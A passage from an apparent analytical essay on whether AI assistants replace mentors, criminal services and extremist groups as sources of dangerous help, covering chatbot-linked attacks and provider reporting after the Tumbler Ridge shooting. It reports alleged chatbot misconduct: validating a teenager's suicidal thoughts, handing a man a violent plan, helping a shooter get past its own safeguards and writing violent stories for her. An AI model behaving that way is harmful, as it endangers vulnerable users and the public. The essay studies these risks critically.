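We also don't know what the pupils were getting. Ouellet, Bouchard and Thomas (2024) point out in *The intangible benefits of criminal mentorship* that earlier studies contain little about what a mentor gives a pupil directly. It could be technique, introductions to buyers and accomplices, or confidence. An AI assistant could supply much of the technique and perhaps some confidence, but it couldn't introduce a pupil to accomplices.

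### Selling the result instead of the skill

A mentor spends years on one pupil, but cybercriminals found a way to serve many more people without teaching them anything. Hughes and colleagues describe how it developed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of skilled hackers built their own tools. Larger communities formed during the 1990s, and beginners in them started out with tools made by others. Then some hackers began to sell their tools. These were hard to use, so people also began selling help with setting them up and running them. Eventually sellers found it more profitable to keep the tool, do the difficult work themselves and charge for access, an arrangement known as cybercrime-as-a-service.

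Renting also spares the seller from having to explain an attack to prove that it works, since the customer can see the result.

The trade has since divided into specialities. Some groups break into networks and sell the access, while others rent out botnets (large collections of hijacked computers). Some businesses employ low-paid staff with almost no technical skill to run largely automated tools. Nurse and Bada (2019), in *The Group Element of Cybercrime*, describe customers ordering custom malware or an attack that knocks a chosen website offline. Citing Europol, the European Union's police agency, they say traditional organised criminals use such services to commit high-tech crimes they barely understand.

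Hughes and colleagues found a reliance on ready-made tools that suggests a very large effect, but neither study counts the customers or estimates how many would have committed the same crimes without a seller. Some customers could have learned the skill themselves but preferred to pay.

Even so, once tools are sold, limiting the number of people who have the know-how doesn't limit the number who can do harm. Suppose 20 people can build a tool and 2,000 others rent it. Mocking beginners, vetting them and refusing to teach them could keep the number of builders at 20 without stopping any of the 2,000 from using the tool.

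If the seller of a rented service is arrested or loses interest, every customer loses the ability at once, whereas a trained pupil keeps it. AI agents could remove this dependence on the seller. Hughes and colleagues imagine a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", with software doing the work of all the specialists for one person. They present it as an extreme possibility and found little sign of it on the forums, although one of the thefts Anthropic described in September 2026 came fairly close. A person using such software would depend on an AI company instead of a criminal, or on no supplier if he used an open-weight model.

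### Groups that supply the motive

Mentors and sellers mostly deal with people who already want to commit a crime. Some online groups try to create the wish.

The Terrorgram Collective was a white supremacist network that operated mainly on Telegram. One of its leaders, Dallas Humber, ran it from her home in a California suburb between July 2022 and September 2024. In December 2025 a judge sentenced her to 30 years in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison*, she and other members solicited murders and attacks on infrastructure, and gave would-be attackers "technical, inspirational, and operational guidance". The department links the group to shootings in Slovakia and Brazil that killed six people, to a stabbing in Turkey that injured five, and to several plots in the United States and Australia.

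That list shows how far the group reached, but not how many of the attacks would have happened without it. Prosecutors describe the attackers as "inspired and guided" by the group, and "inspired" may mean only that they had read its publications. The connection is firmer in the Turkish case, where the attacker knew he would have an audience. Courthouse News reports from the indictment that the 18-year-old announced his plan in a Terrorgram chat on the morning of the attack, with a link to a livestream, and cited earlier attackers whom the group honoured as "Saints".

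A smaller group, Maniac Murder Cult, worked in a similar way. Its leader, a Georgian named Michail Chkhikvishvili and known as "Commander Butcher", recruited people to commit violence and distributed instructions for making weapons, according to MCAC's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes* (2026). He also planned a mass attack in New York, but the person he picked to carry it out was an undercover FBI employee. Moldova later extradited Chkhikvishvili.

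Know-how hardly matters in the network called 764. Members befriend vulnerable people online, most often girls, and then use threats and blackmail to make them hurt themselves or produce sexual images. They share recordings to raise their standing with other members, so the group mostly provides an audience. In August 2026 a judge sentenced Kyle Spitze, a 27-year-old from Tennessee, to 77 years in prison, the longest federal sentence so far for anyone associated with 764. ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026) reports that Spitze had claimed online to have groomed more than 2,600 victims. Prosecutors said two of his victims took their own lives.

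Spitze had reason to exaggerate, because numbers like that bring status. The official figures are more reliable, though they count investigations rather than crimes. In February 2026 the FBI was investigating more than 350 people connected with 764 and its offshoots, and all 56 of its field offices were involved, according to The Washington Times (2026). By August it had more than 450 open cases in a wider category, which it calls nihilistic violent extremism, nearly twice as many as a year before. Some of that growth must reflect how hard the FBI was looking. In *Violent Online Networks Target Vulnerable and Underage Populations Across the United States* (2025), it had warned the public of a "sharp increase". *Prosecuting 764*, by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, mentions another warning in March 2026.

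Users of pro-suicide forums direct encouragement at fellow members. Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) describes one forum, which the charity does not name, where users encourage vulnerable people to die and in some cases groom them. It reports at least 133 deaths in Britain, and the charity later counted 164 deaths. The youngest person known to the charity to have died after using the forum was 13.

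Both figures count deaths by a method that the forum promotes, so they probably include people who never visited it. They also miss forum users who died in other ways. Timing is better evidence that the forum made a difference. The charity reviewed 47 reports that coroners in England and Wales had written to prevent further deaths. Only one from the six years before 2019 raised concerns about suicide forums, compared with at least 29 since then, as this forum grew quickly. Part of that increase may be due to coroners becoming more alert to the problem. People who look for such a forum are also already in danger, and some might have died without it, but their vulnerability is a reason to expect encouragement to affect them more.

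Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that the forum's provider had itself pinned or reposted illegal material (*Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers*, 2026). Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 in May 2026 and had not received the money by July. By then the forum had blocked most visitors from Britain, and Ofcom said it had no further legal routes available. The forum had previously blocked them in July 2025, but Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) records that its landing page at first promoted ways round the block. LBC also found that the forum had expanded into gaming, where it could reach people who had not gone looking for it.

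### Why a group shuts out one person and courts another

The earlier rule for answering a stranger, p > c / (b + c), applies to these groups as well as to the suspicious ones. The invented clandestine group had to be about 95 percent sure that a newcomer was genuine, because the loss from an informer (c) was 20 times the gain from a genuine recruit (b). If b is instead five times c, the threshold falls to 1/6, and the group should answer almost anyone.

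Terrorgram's leaders seem to have seen their position in the second way. An attacker in another country could carry out the violence they wanted, and if the police caught him, he could name only pseudonyms. Humber's 30-year sentence suggests that she underestimated c. Chkhikvishvili apparently did too, and he would have been safer if he had adopted the Saudi recruiters' habits. The pro-suicide forum's provider has judged its risks more accurately, at least in Britain, where it has not paid its fine.

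Whether a group turns a newcomer away also depends on what he is asking for. After the stabbing in Turkey, Humber wrote that the attacker was "100% our guy" but that she couldn't give him an honorary title because he was not white. Al-Qaeda's leaders in Saudi Arabia, for a different reason, refused people who volunteered online and told them to form their own cells. Admitting a stranger exposes a group's members, while urging him to act alone carries little risk for the group. So someone a group has rejected may still have received its full encouragement.

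A group's aims also matter, as they did for the two extremist forums that David and Risius compared. The group 764 may want a newcomer as a member or as a victim, and its members are friendly at first in either case.

Court cases may mislead us about how common each sort of group is. Police can more easily infiltrate groups that seek out strangers, so these groups will appear in prosecutions more often than their numbers warrant. Jailing a leader may not cut off their contacts. Raw Story's *‘Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist’ grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025) reports prosecutors' claim that Humber kept in touch with members and attackers by letter, telephone and video call while awaiting sentencing.

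### What an assistant adds when a group is open

In the earlier example of alternative routes, an assistant raised a seeker's chance of being taught from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If an open group would already help nine people in ten, the same assistant would add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, an eighth as much. A trial that compares novices who have an assistant with novices who have only the internet will therefore overstate what the assistant adds for someone who already belongs to a group like Terrorgram. Its estimate may be about right for someone who wants to culture a virus, since no forum is known to welcome and help people trying to do that.

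But this counts only help, and open groups also affect how many people try. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people who are angry enough to be at risk:

| | People who try | Chance each succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have only the group | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| An assistant replaces the group and doesn't encourage them | 8 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| An assistant encourages them | 40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |

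In the second row, the assistant teaches better than the group, yet fewer people get hurt. An assistant that doubles the chance of success reduces harm only if it also cuts the number of people who try by more than half. The amount of harm therefore depends largely on whether assistants tend to calm such people or encourage them.

There is some evidence that AI assistants can calm people. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed in. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, which an ordinary assistant isn't told to do. People who agree to take part in a study are also presumably easier to persuade than people in a Terrorgram chat.

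It is also unclear how many people an assistant would draw away from these groups. Members of hacking forums said they came for company, and this must be even more true of 764, where the reward is other members' admiration. An assistant can't provide that admiration or make anyone a "Saint". The people most likely to leave are those who wanted only instructions, and they were probably getting the least encouragement.

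Evidence that an assistant can supply encouragement comes mainly from individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate. Members of a pro-suicide forum would have no reason to recommend a helpline, but an assistant that tends to agree with its user may do so in one reply and affirm the user's despair in the next.

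A group could also use assistants itself. In the cyber coaching that Levenson describes, a recruiter who leaves the technical questions to an AI model has more time for encouragement. Humber's group had to provide both the technical help and the encouragement. If a recruiter like her used an assistant, it would add to the group rather than replace it, because her followers would still have the group's approval and could also ask the assistant as many questions as they needed.

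## Violent plots in which attackers consulted chatbots

Some recent attackers have asked chatbots practical questions, and investigators have found the conversations. We can therefore ask whether the chatbot replaced a teacher, an accomplice, or only a search engine.

### Two counts

In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identify at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. They cover only Europe and North America. They analyse twelve violent plots and set aside the many extremists who use AI only for propaganda. In one recent case, police arrested a Montreal teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

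Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit in London, has a much higher count. Its press release *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (1 July 2026) refers to more than 30 public cases involving at least 11 AI tools and links them to more than 70 deaths.

The counts differ mainly because Tech Against Terrorism also includes non-terrorist mass violence and doesn't limit itself to two continents. For example, McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, connects the group's work to a bombing in Delhi. Which incidents count as terrorism is also open to argument. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, discusses three incidents from the first half of 2025 and says it is unclear whether at least two of them qualify.

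The death toll depends heavily on a few events. The Delhi bombing killed 11 people besides the bomber. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada killed eight, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. If the count includes both, they account for about a quarter of the deaths. The Delhi case also shows that "linked to" is a loose description.

### Four attacks

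On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, shot himself in a vehicle that exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. Several other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and they knew of no accomplice. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public and had warned him against doing harm. He had years of military training, so he probably needed such help less than most people who ask these questions.

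Guy Bartkus consulted a chatbot and also worked with a human partner. On 17 May 2025 he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and wrecking the building. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that he had met Daniel Park in online forums for people who oppose having children. Prosecutors said that Park sent him explosive materials in January and then stayed with him for two weeks, when the two were "running experiments" in a garage. Three days before Park arrived, Bartkus had asked an AI chat application how to make powerful explosions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*.

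Park had been buying materials since 2022, and investigators later found handwritten notes on explosives at his home. So Bartkus could get supplies, practice and probably some knowledge from Park. The chatbot may have helped him prepare for the visit, but he then had nearly four months to learn in other ways. Investigators could not conclusively establish that the bomb contained the main material he had asked about, so we can't tell whether he used the chatbot's answer. Park died in custody a few weeks after his arrest, so no trial tested the prosecutors' account.

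Umar un Nabi, a doctor who taught at a university, blew up a car near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November 2025. According to the charge sheet described by The Week (2026), he had begun reviving a dormant al-Qaeda-linked group and training recruits in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. ThePrint's *NIA chargesheets three more in Red Fort blast case* (2026) reports that Indian investigators have charged 13 people in all.

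Another member of the group made the reported chatbot searches, which were about a different weapon. PTI's *Delhi Red Fort blast* (2026) says that Jasir Bilal Wani, whom officials call the group's "in-house engineer", used YouTube and ChatGPT to find out how to make a rocket. Nabi had researched rockets himself and gave Wani guidance. The group tested some in a forest, and Wani later showed investigators that he could make working ones. He also bought parts for the car bomb, but none of the reported searches were about it, so they are not grounds for including the 11 people it killed in a death toll for AI-assisted attacks.

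The fourth attacker was a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. He used ChatGPT to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack. A stabbing takes no scarce skill, so the chatbot did not replace an expert who might have refused to teach him.

| Attack | Human help | Subject of the questions | Would a search engine have served? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
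| Las Vegas, January 2025 | No known accomplice, but military training | Explosives | Probably | Attacker died, others had minor injuries |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | A partner who sent materials and experimented with him | Explosives | Probably | Attacker died, others injured, clinic wrecked |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | None known | A manifesto and preparations | For the preparations, probably | Classmates injured |
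| Delhi, November 2025 | An organised group with a leader who trained recruits | Rockets | Probably, since he also used YouTube | Rockets tested, but a car bomb killed 11 |

Writing before the Delhi attack, Wells found no public case in which AI had clearly given an attacker something that was hard to get by other means. The Delhi charge sheet gives little reason to change that conclusion.

### Would they have kept looking?

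A chatbot that gives an attacker information available elsewhere has not revealed a secret, but it may still have made a difference. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he argues that chatbots help people who lack the time, resources or ability.

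Suppose an answer takes 40 hours to find with a search engine and 10 hours with a chatbot. Of 100 people who want it, 50 are willing to spend at least 10 hours, but only 20 would spend 40. The chatbot therefore raises the number who get the answer from 20 to 50. If all 50 were put on trial, an expert witness could truthfully testify in each case that the information was already on the internet, even though 30 of them would have given up without the chatbot.

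Unlike those 30, the attackers in Palm Springs and Delhi spent months on their plans and had help from others. People like the 30 may well give up when the practical work begins, in which case their plots would rarely reach a court.

Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI now gives lone attackers some of the coaching that members of armed groups used to provide online from conflict zones, although he doesn't think it has replaced people. If he is right, police lose the chance to intercept messages like those that gave Zazi away. But a fall in the number of remote coaches wouldn't prove his point, because by 2019 Islamic State had lost the territory where many of them worked. Dass also doubts that AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, because success depends on much more than information.

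In one alleged case, the chatbot provided the plan itself. According to his family's lawsuit, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, went to Miami International Airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck that Google's Gemini had told him about. No truck appeared, and he later took his own life. Google replied that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect, according to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*.

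He had no group and, by his family's account, no violent plan until Gemini gave him one. If that account is correct, the case that he "needed AI" is far stronger than in any of the four attacks, since a search engine would not have sent him to the airport. He seems to have gained no technical skill, so the harm came from an additional attempt rather than a better chance of success.

### An organised group with its own AI specialists

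Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, already had commanders, weapons and years of experience. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members, some several times. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants to plan attacks, maintain weapons, make explosives more powerful and review what had gone wrong.

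Although the AI assistants were open to anyone, Boko Haram let only a few of its members use them directly. Foreign operatives, some with links to Islamic State, visited between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use the assistants. The factions then set up special units to run the accounts. Lower-ranking fighters generally had to send their questions to the commanders or the units and wait for an answer.

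Some of the advice seems to have been useful. One former Boko Haram fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes more sense. A good infantry officer could have given the same advice, but the group may not have had access to one.

Even with advice from AI, the fighters sometimes still had to practice. One faction used AI to work out how to jump trenches on motorcycles, as people did in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another former fighter, who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

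These accounts rely on the memories of former members, who could be wrong about what caused an improvement. A faction that starts using AI while foreign trainers are visiting may improve because of the trainers. Juelich does not measure how much AI helped or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But she has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, considers the interviews consistent with his own research, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

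The interviews count against Wells's view that terrorist groups had been slow to take up AI and had mostly experimented with it. He relied on public cases, and Juelich had to spend years building trust before anyone would tell her about this case.

### How many cases should we expect?

Even if chatbots gave attackers no advantage, some attackers would use them, because so many people do. Wells noted in 2025 that some AI companies had hundreds of millions of users, and that many people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. He predicted that chatbots would appear in more terrorism investigations even without a major change in how extremists used them.

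The number of publicly known cases is roughly

N × q × d

where N is the number of plots, q is the share of plotters who consult a chatbot about their plans, and d is the chance that investigators find the conversation and make it public. Suppose there are 100 plots in a year, 40 percent of the plotters consult a chatbot, and a quarter of those conversations become public. That makes 10 known cases. If two years later 60 percent consult one and half of the conversations become public, there will be 30. The count has tripled, with the same number of plots and possibly no extra harm.

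Nobody knows the value of d. DW reports that security agencies often don't release details of how an attacker used AI, which keeps d low. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer also leaves no record with a provider. But a chatbot conversation that does survive is unusually good evidence because it has a date and the exact words, whereas a spoken conversation between plotters leaves no transcript. Investigators may therefore learn more about the chatbot's part in a plot than about a human partner's, even if the partner mattered more.

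Journalists and police also mention chatbots because they are new. They rarely mention that a bomber used a search engine. As chatbots become ordinary, the number of reported cases could stop rising or even fall while attackers use chatbots more.

### What a comparison would look like

ICCT and Tech Against Terrorism both start with cases in which someone used AI. Their counts can show what attackers ask about, but not whether those attackers did better than attackers who didn't use AI. Finding that out would require a list of all known plots that records who used a chatbot and how far each plot got.

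A simple comparison of the two groups could still give the wrong answer, because people with less training have more reason to ask. In this invented example, a chatbot doubles an untrained plotter's chance of success, from 10 to 20 percent, and does nothing for a trained one:

| | Plotters | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a chatbot | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Trained, without one | 30 | 15 | 50% |
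| Untrained, with a chatbot | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Untrained, without one | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All with a chatbot | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| All without one | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Overall, plotters who use chatbots succeed less often, but this doesn't show that chatbots hold attackers back. A comparison like this could also make chatbots seem more helpful to attackers than they are, because a thorough plotter may consult manuals, videos, friends and a chatbot, and succeed because he is thorough.

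Researchers would therefore need to compare lone attackers with other lone attackers, and people attempting a difficult weapon with others attempting the same one. They would also need to know about each attacker's earlier training and help from other people. With only 11 or 30 cases, most of these groups would contain one or two people. Including plots from before late 2022 would add cases, but policing and the popularity of different weapons have also changed since then.

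A more practical test would be for police to give the plotter's questions, without the chatbot's answers, to people with similar education and time how long they take to find adequate answers with a search engine. The chatbot probably made little difference if most people needed ten minutes, but it probably mattered if most gave up and the attacker actually used what it told him. Investigators would have to run the test privately because the questions in some cases are themselves sensitive.

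The broadest assessments so far find no sudden change. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to planning but not to transform terrorism suddenly. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, reviewed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found the threat persistent but not fundamentally transformed. Most of those reports came out in 2025, so many of them must describe events from 2024 or earlier. The reports would also be a poor way to detect a change among beginners. If lone novices carried out two of every 50 successful attacks and chatbots doubled that to four, the total would rise only to 52.

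## Witnesses: who notices a person asking

Investigators mostly read a plotter's chatbot conversations after an attack, but people who deal with a plotter can report him beforehand. Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas, seems to have had no accomplices, but he still had to buy materials from somebody. In early 2011 he tried to order a chemical from an American supplier. According to prosecutors, the supplier found the order suspicious and told the FBI. Agents arrested him within a month, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison.

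Anyone consulted by a person seeking dangerous know-how may refuse to help, try to dissuade him, or report him. Only someone who has the know-how can withhold it, but a friend who knows nothing about bombs can still try to dissuade him or report him.

### How often attackers tell someone

*Bombing Alone* (Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, 2014) examines 119 people in the United States and Europe who carried out or planned terrorist attacks on their own. In 82 percent of cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot. In 64 percent, the plotter had told family or friends that he intended to do something violent. The study relies heavily on news reports, which probably miss some of these conversations. However, relatives may remember a vague remark as a clear warning once they know what happened.

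School attackers tell people too. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. In 81 percent of the attacks, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it, and in 59 percent more than one did. Nearly all of these people were friends, classmates or siblings, and they rarely told an adult.

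The Secret Service later examined 67 averted plots to attack schools from 2006 to 2018. About 94 percent of the plotters had revealed their intentions, and most of the plots were discovered because somebody reported what they had seen or heard. So plotters seem to reveal their plans often, whether or not the attack happens, and a lot depends on what the listener does. These samples exaggerate the contrast, though, because a plot that nobody hears about is unlikely to appear among the averted ones, even if the plotter loses interest.

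Listeners have understandable reasons for doing nothing. In a small follow-up study of students who had known about a planned attack, some had not believed it would happen. Students who trusted the adults at their school were more willing to speak up.

Several witnesses can together have a substantial chance of exposing a seeker, even if each is unlikely to report him. Suppose he consults three people and each independently has a 0.2 chance of reporting him. His chance of going unreported is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, close to the 0.5 in the first worked example. If an assistant replaces two of the three, his chance of going unreported rises to 0.8. The assistant's provider would have to notice and report 36 percent of such seekers to bring that chance back to 0.51.

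Plotters who also want approval or an audience may still talk to people. The greater danger is that some will confide in the assistant instead, and a friend who might have worried about them will hear nothing.

### Helpers who work for the police

Some witnesses go looking for plotters. An undercover officer or paid informant poses as a helper, as the trainer in the Ohio case did, and records what the seeker says. *Illusion of Justice* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, found that nearly half of the more than 500 federal terrorism convictions in the United States since September 2001 came from cases involving informants. In almost 30 percent, the informant played an active part in the plot.

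Critics say such operations create plotters. In 2009 the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, over a plan to bomb synagogues. An informant had offered their leader $250,000 and supplied the fake bombs. The judge who sentenced them said only the government could have made a terrorist out of the leader, and in 2023 she ordered the release of the other three.

Parents may hesitate to call the FBI about a child after hearing what happened to Mohamed Osman Mohamud. His father contacted the FBI in 2009 because he was worried about him. In November 2010, Mohamud, then 19, tried to set off what he thought was a car bomb at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon. Undercover agents had supplied the fake bomb. By the FBI's account, an agent had earlier suggested several ways to serve the cause, including simply praying, and Mohamud had chosen violence. A jury rejected his claim of entrapment,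 and he was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

Both sides are arguing about what these people would have done without the undercover helper. On the invented odds used earlier, 80 of every 100 people caught in such operations might never have found a real teacher, but only 40 would have gone untaught if they could also turn to an assistant. AI therefore weakens the critics' argument that the target could never have found help elsewhere, at least where he mainly lacked instructions. It also makes the operations harder to run, because someone with a good assistant has less reason to answer an agent's message. (It would have made little difference to the Newburgh men, whose leader wanted the money.)

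### Tumbler Ridge

An AI provider can be a witness too. It has the seeker's exact words, but nobody may be reading them, and it knows little about the person's life outside the chat. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian mining town of about 2,400 people, has become the main test case for what a provider should do with such a record.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of 17-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar. The Wall Street Journal later reported that she had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police.

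Its rule at the time was to refer a user only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it says it saw no credible or imminent planning (1News, 2026). It also argued that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers turned up unannounced. That concern is reasonable in general, but it is a weaker reason for doing nothing about a case that had already worried several of its own staff.

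The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that she continued through other accounts.

People outside OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble. Police had visited her home several times because of her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025. On one visit they seized guns, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them. US prosecutors allege that from November she discussed the attack in private messages with James Cody Bryant, a man in Washington State whom she met online. In January she allegedly asked whether he would report her, and he promised not to. Prosecutors say he tried to talk her out of the attack but later agreed to broadcast it. The day before, she had allegedly told him she didn't want to go ahead unless she was certain somebody would livestream it. He now faces a charge of conspiracy to murder.

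On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and finally herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Ten days later the public learned that the company had banned her eight months before the shooting, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

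Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and called the meeting disappointing. The company then changed its procedures and said that under the new ones it would refer the June 2025 account to police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

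Victims' families sued in April. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits at the start of September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for these, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. It alleges, based on whistleblowers' accounts to the Wall Street Journal, that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province wants damages and a court order requiring the company to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

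More serious allegations followed in September, when *Mother Jones* published what it said were parts of the conversations, including some in which ChatGPT allegedly helped her get past its own safeguards. The article does not describe its sources (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). The province could not check the excerpts against the originals because OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had given her practical advice about weapon accessories (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). In December, the husband of the murdered educational assistant amended his complaint to allege that the chatbot had repeatedly written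 stories for her in which she shot people (The Canadian Press, *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*, 2026).

No court has ruled on any of this. If the later reports are right and these chats took place after the ban, the June 2025 decision is only part of the problem, because OpenAI would also have missed months of conversations with someone it had already judged too dangerous to keep as a customer.

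### Would one call have prevented it?

The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the police already knew a good deal about her and had not prevented it. A call in June would have reached them eight months before the tragedy, and before the alleged messages to Bryant began.

A call to police might still have mattered because of the guns. A relative told a newspaper that police had returned the seized guns about a month before the attack. If so, a report that she was describing shootings to a chatbot would have been in the file when somebody decided whether to return them. Police said at first that they had never seized the main gun used at the school, but a court filing in November claimed that they had seized and returned it. How much the call would have mattered depends a good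 deal on which account is true.

If the charges are accurate, Bryant knew far more than OpenAI did in June. He knew the target and, on the day of the attack, that it was about to start. His case also shows why having many confidants may offer less protection than their number suggests. Seekers choose whom to tell, and she first asked him whether he would report her.

### How providers decide now

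According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), software flags signs of violence and trained staff read the flagged material in context. They dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The wording is almost the same as in the old rule, but OpenAI now applies it more flexibly. A user doesn't have to mention a target, a method and a time for the rule to apply. People rarely set out a whole plan in a chat, so a rule that required one would miss most cases.

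Between July and September 2026, OpenAI says, it made over 200 referrals to police and other law enforcement agencies. It did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). We therefore can't tell whether it has become much more willing to contact the police since Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of those figures.

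For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and software can recognise known images far more reliably than it can recognise intent.

Police can also ask for records, but this helps only when somebody else has already raised the alarm. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, government requests to OpenAI for the content of conversations rose from 75 to 146, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. In the earlier period, the company disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the 10 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

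Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports this year about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five of those threats came from Claude conversations, and the company identified the users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were serious. Any employer might do the same, but a company that reports doubtful threats against itself should be able to explain why reporting one against a school requires stronger evidence.

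OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their child's account over violence. The alert may prove the more useful measure, because it brings in someone who knows the child. Ending a conversation stops ChatGPT from helping, but OpenAI then sees less of what the user says.

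### False alarms

Planning a massacre is so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning a serious attack. The software flags 80 percent of the plotters and one in 10,000 of the other users. Reviewers refer 75 percent of the flagged plotters to the police, and 1 percent of the other flagged users.

| | Planning an attack | Harmless |
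|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | about 500 million |
| Flagged by software | 40 | about 50,000 |
| Referred to police | 30 | about 500 |

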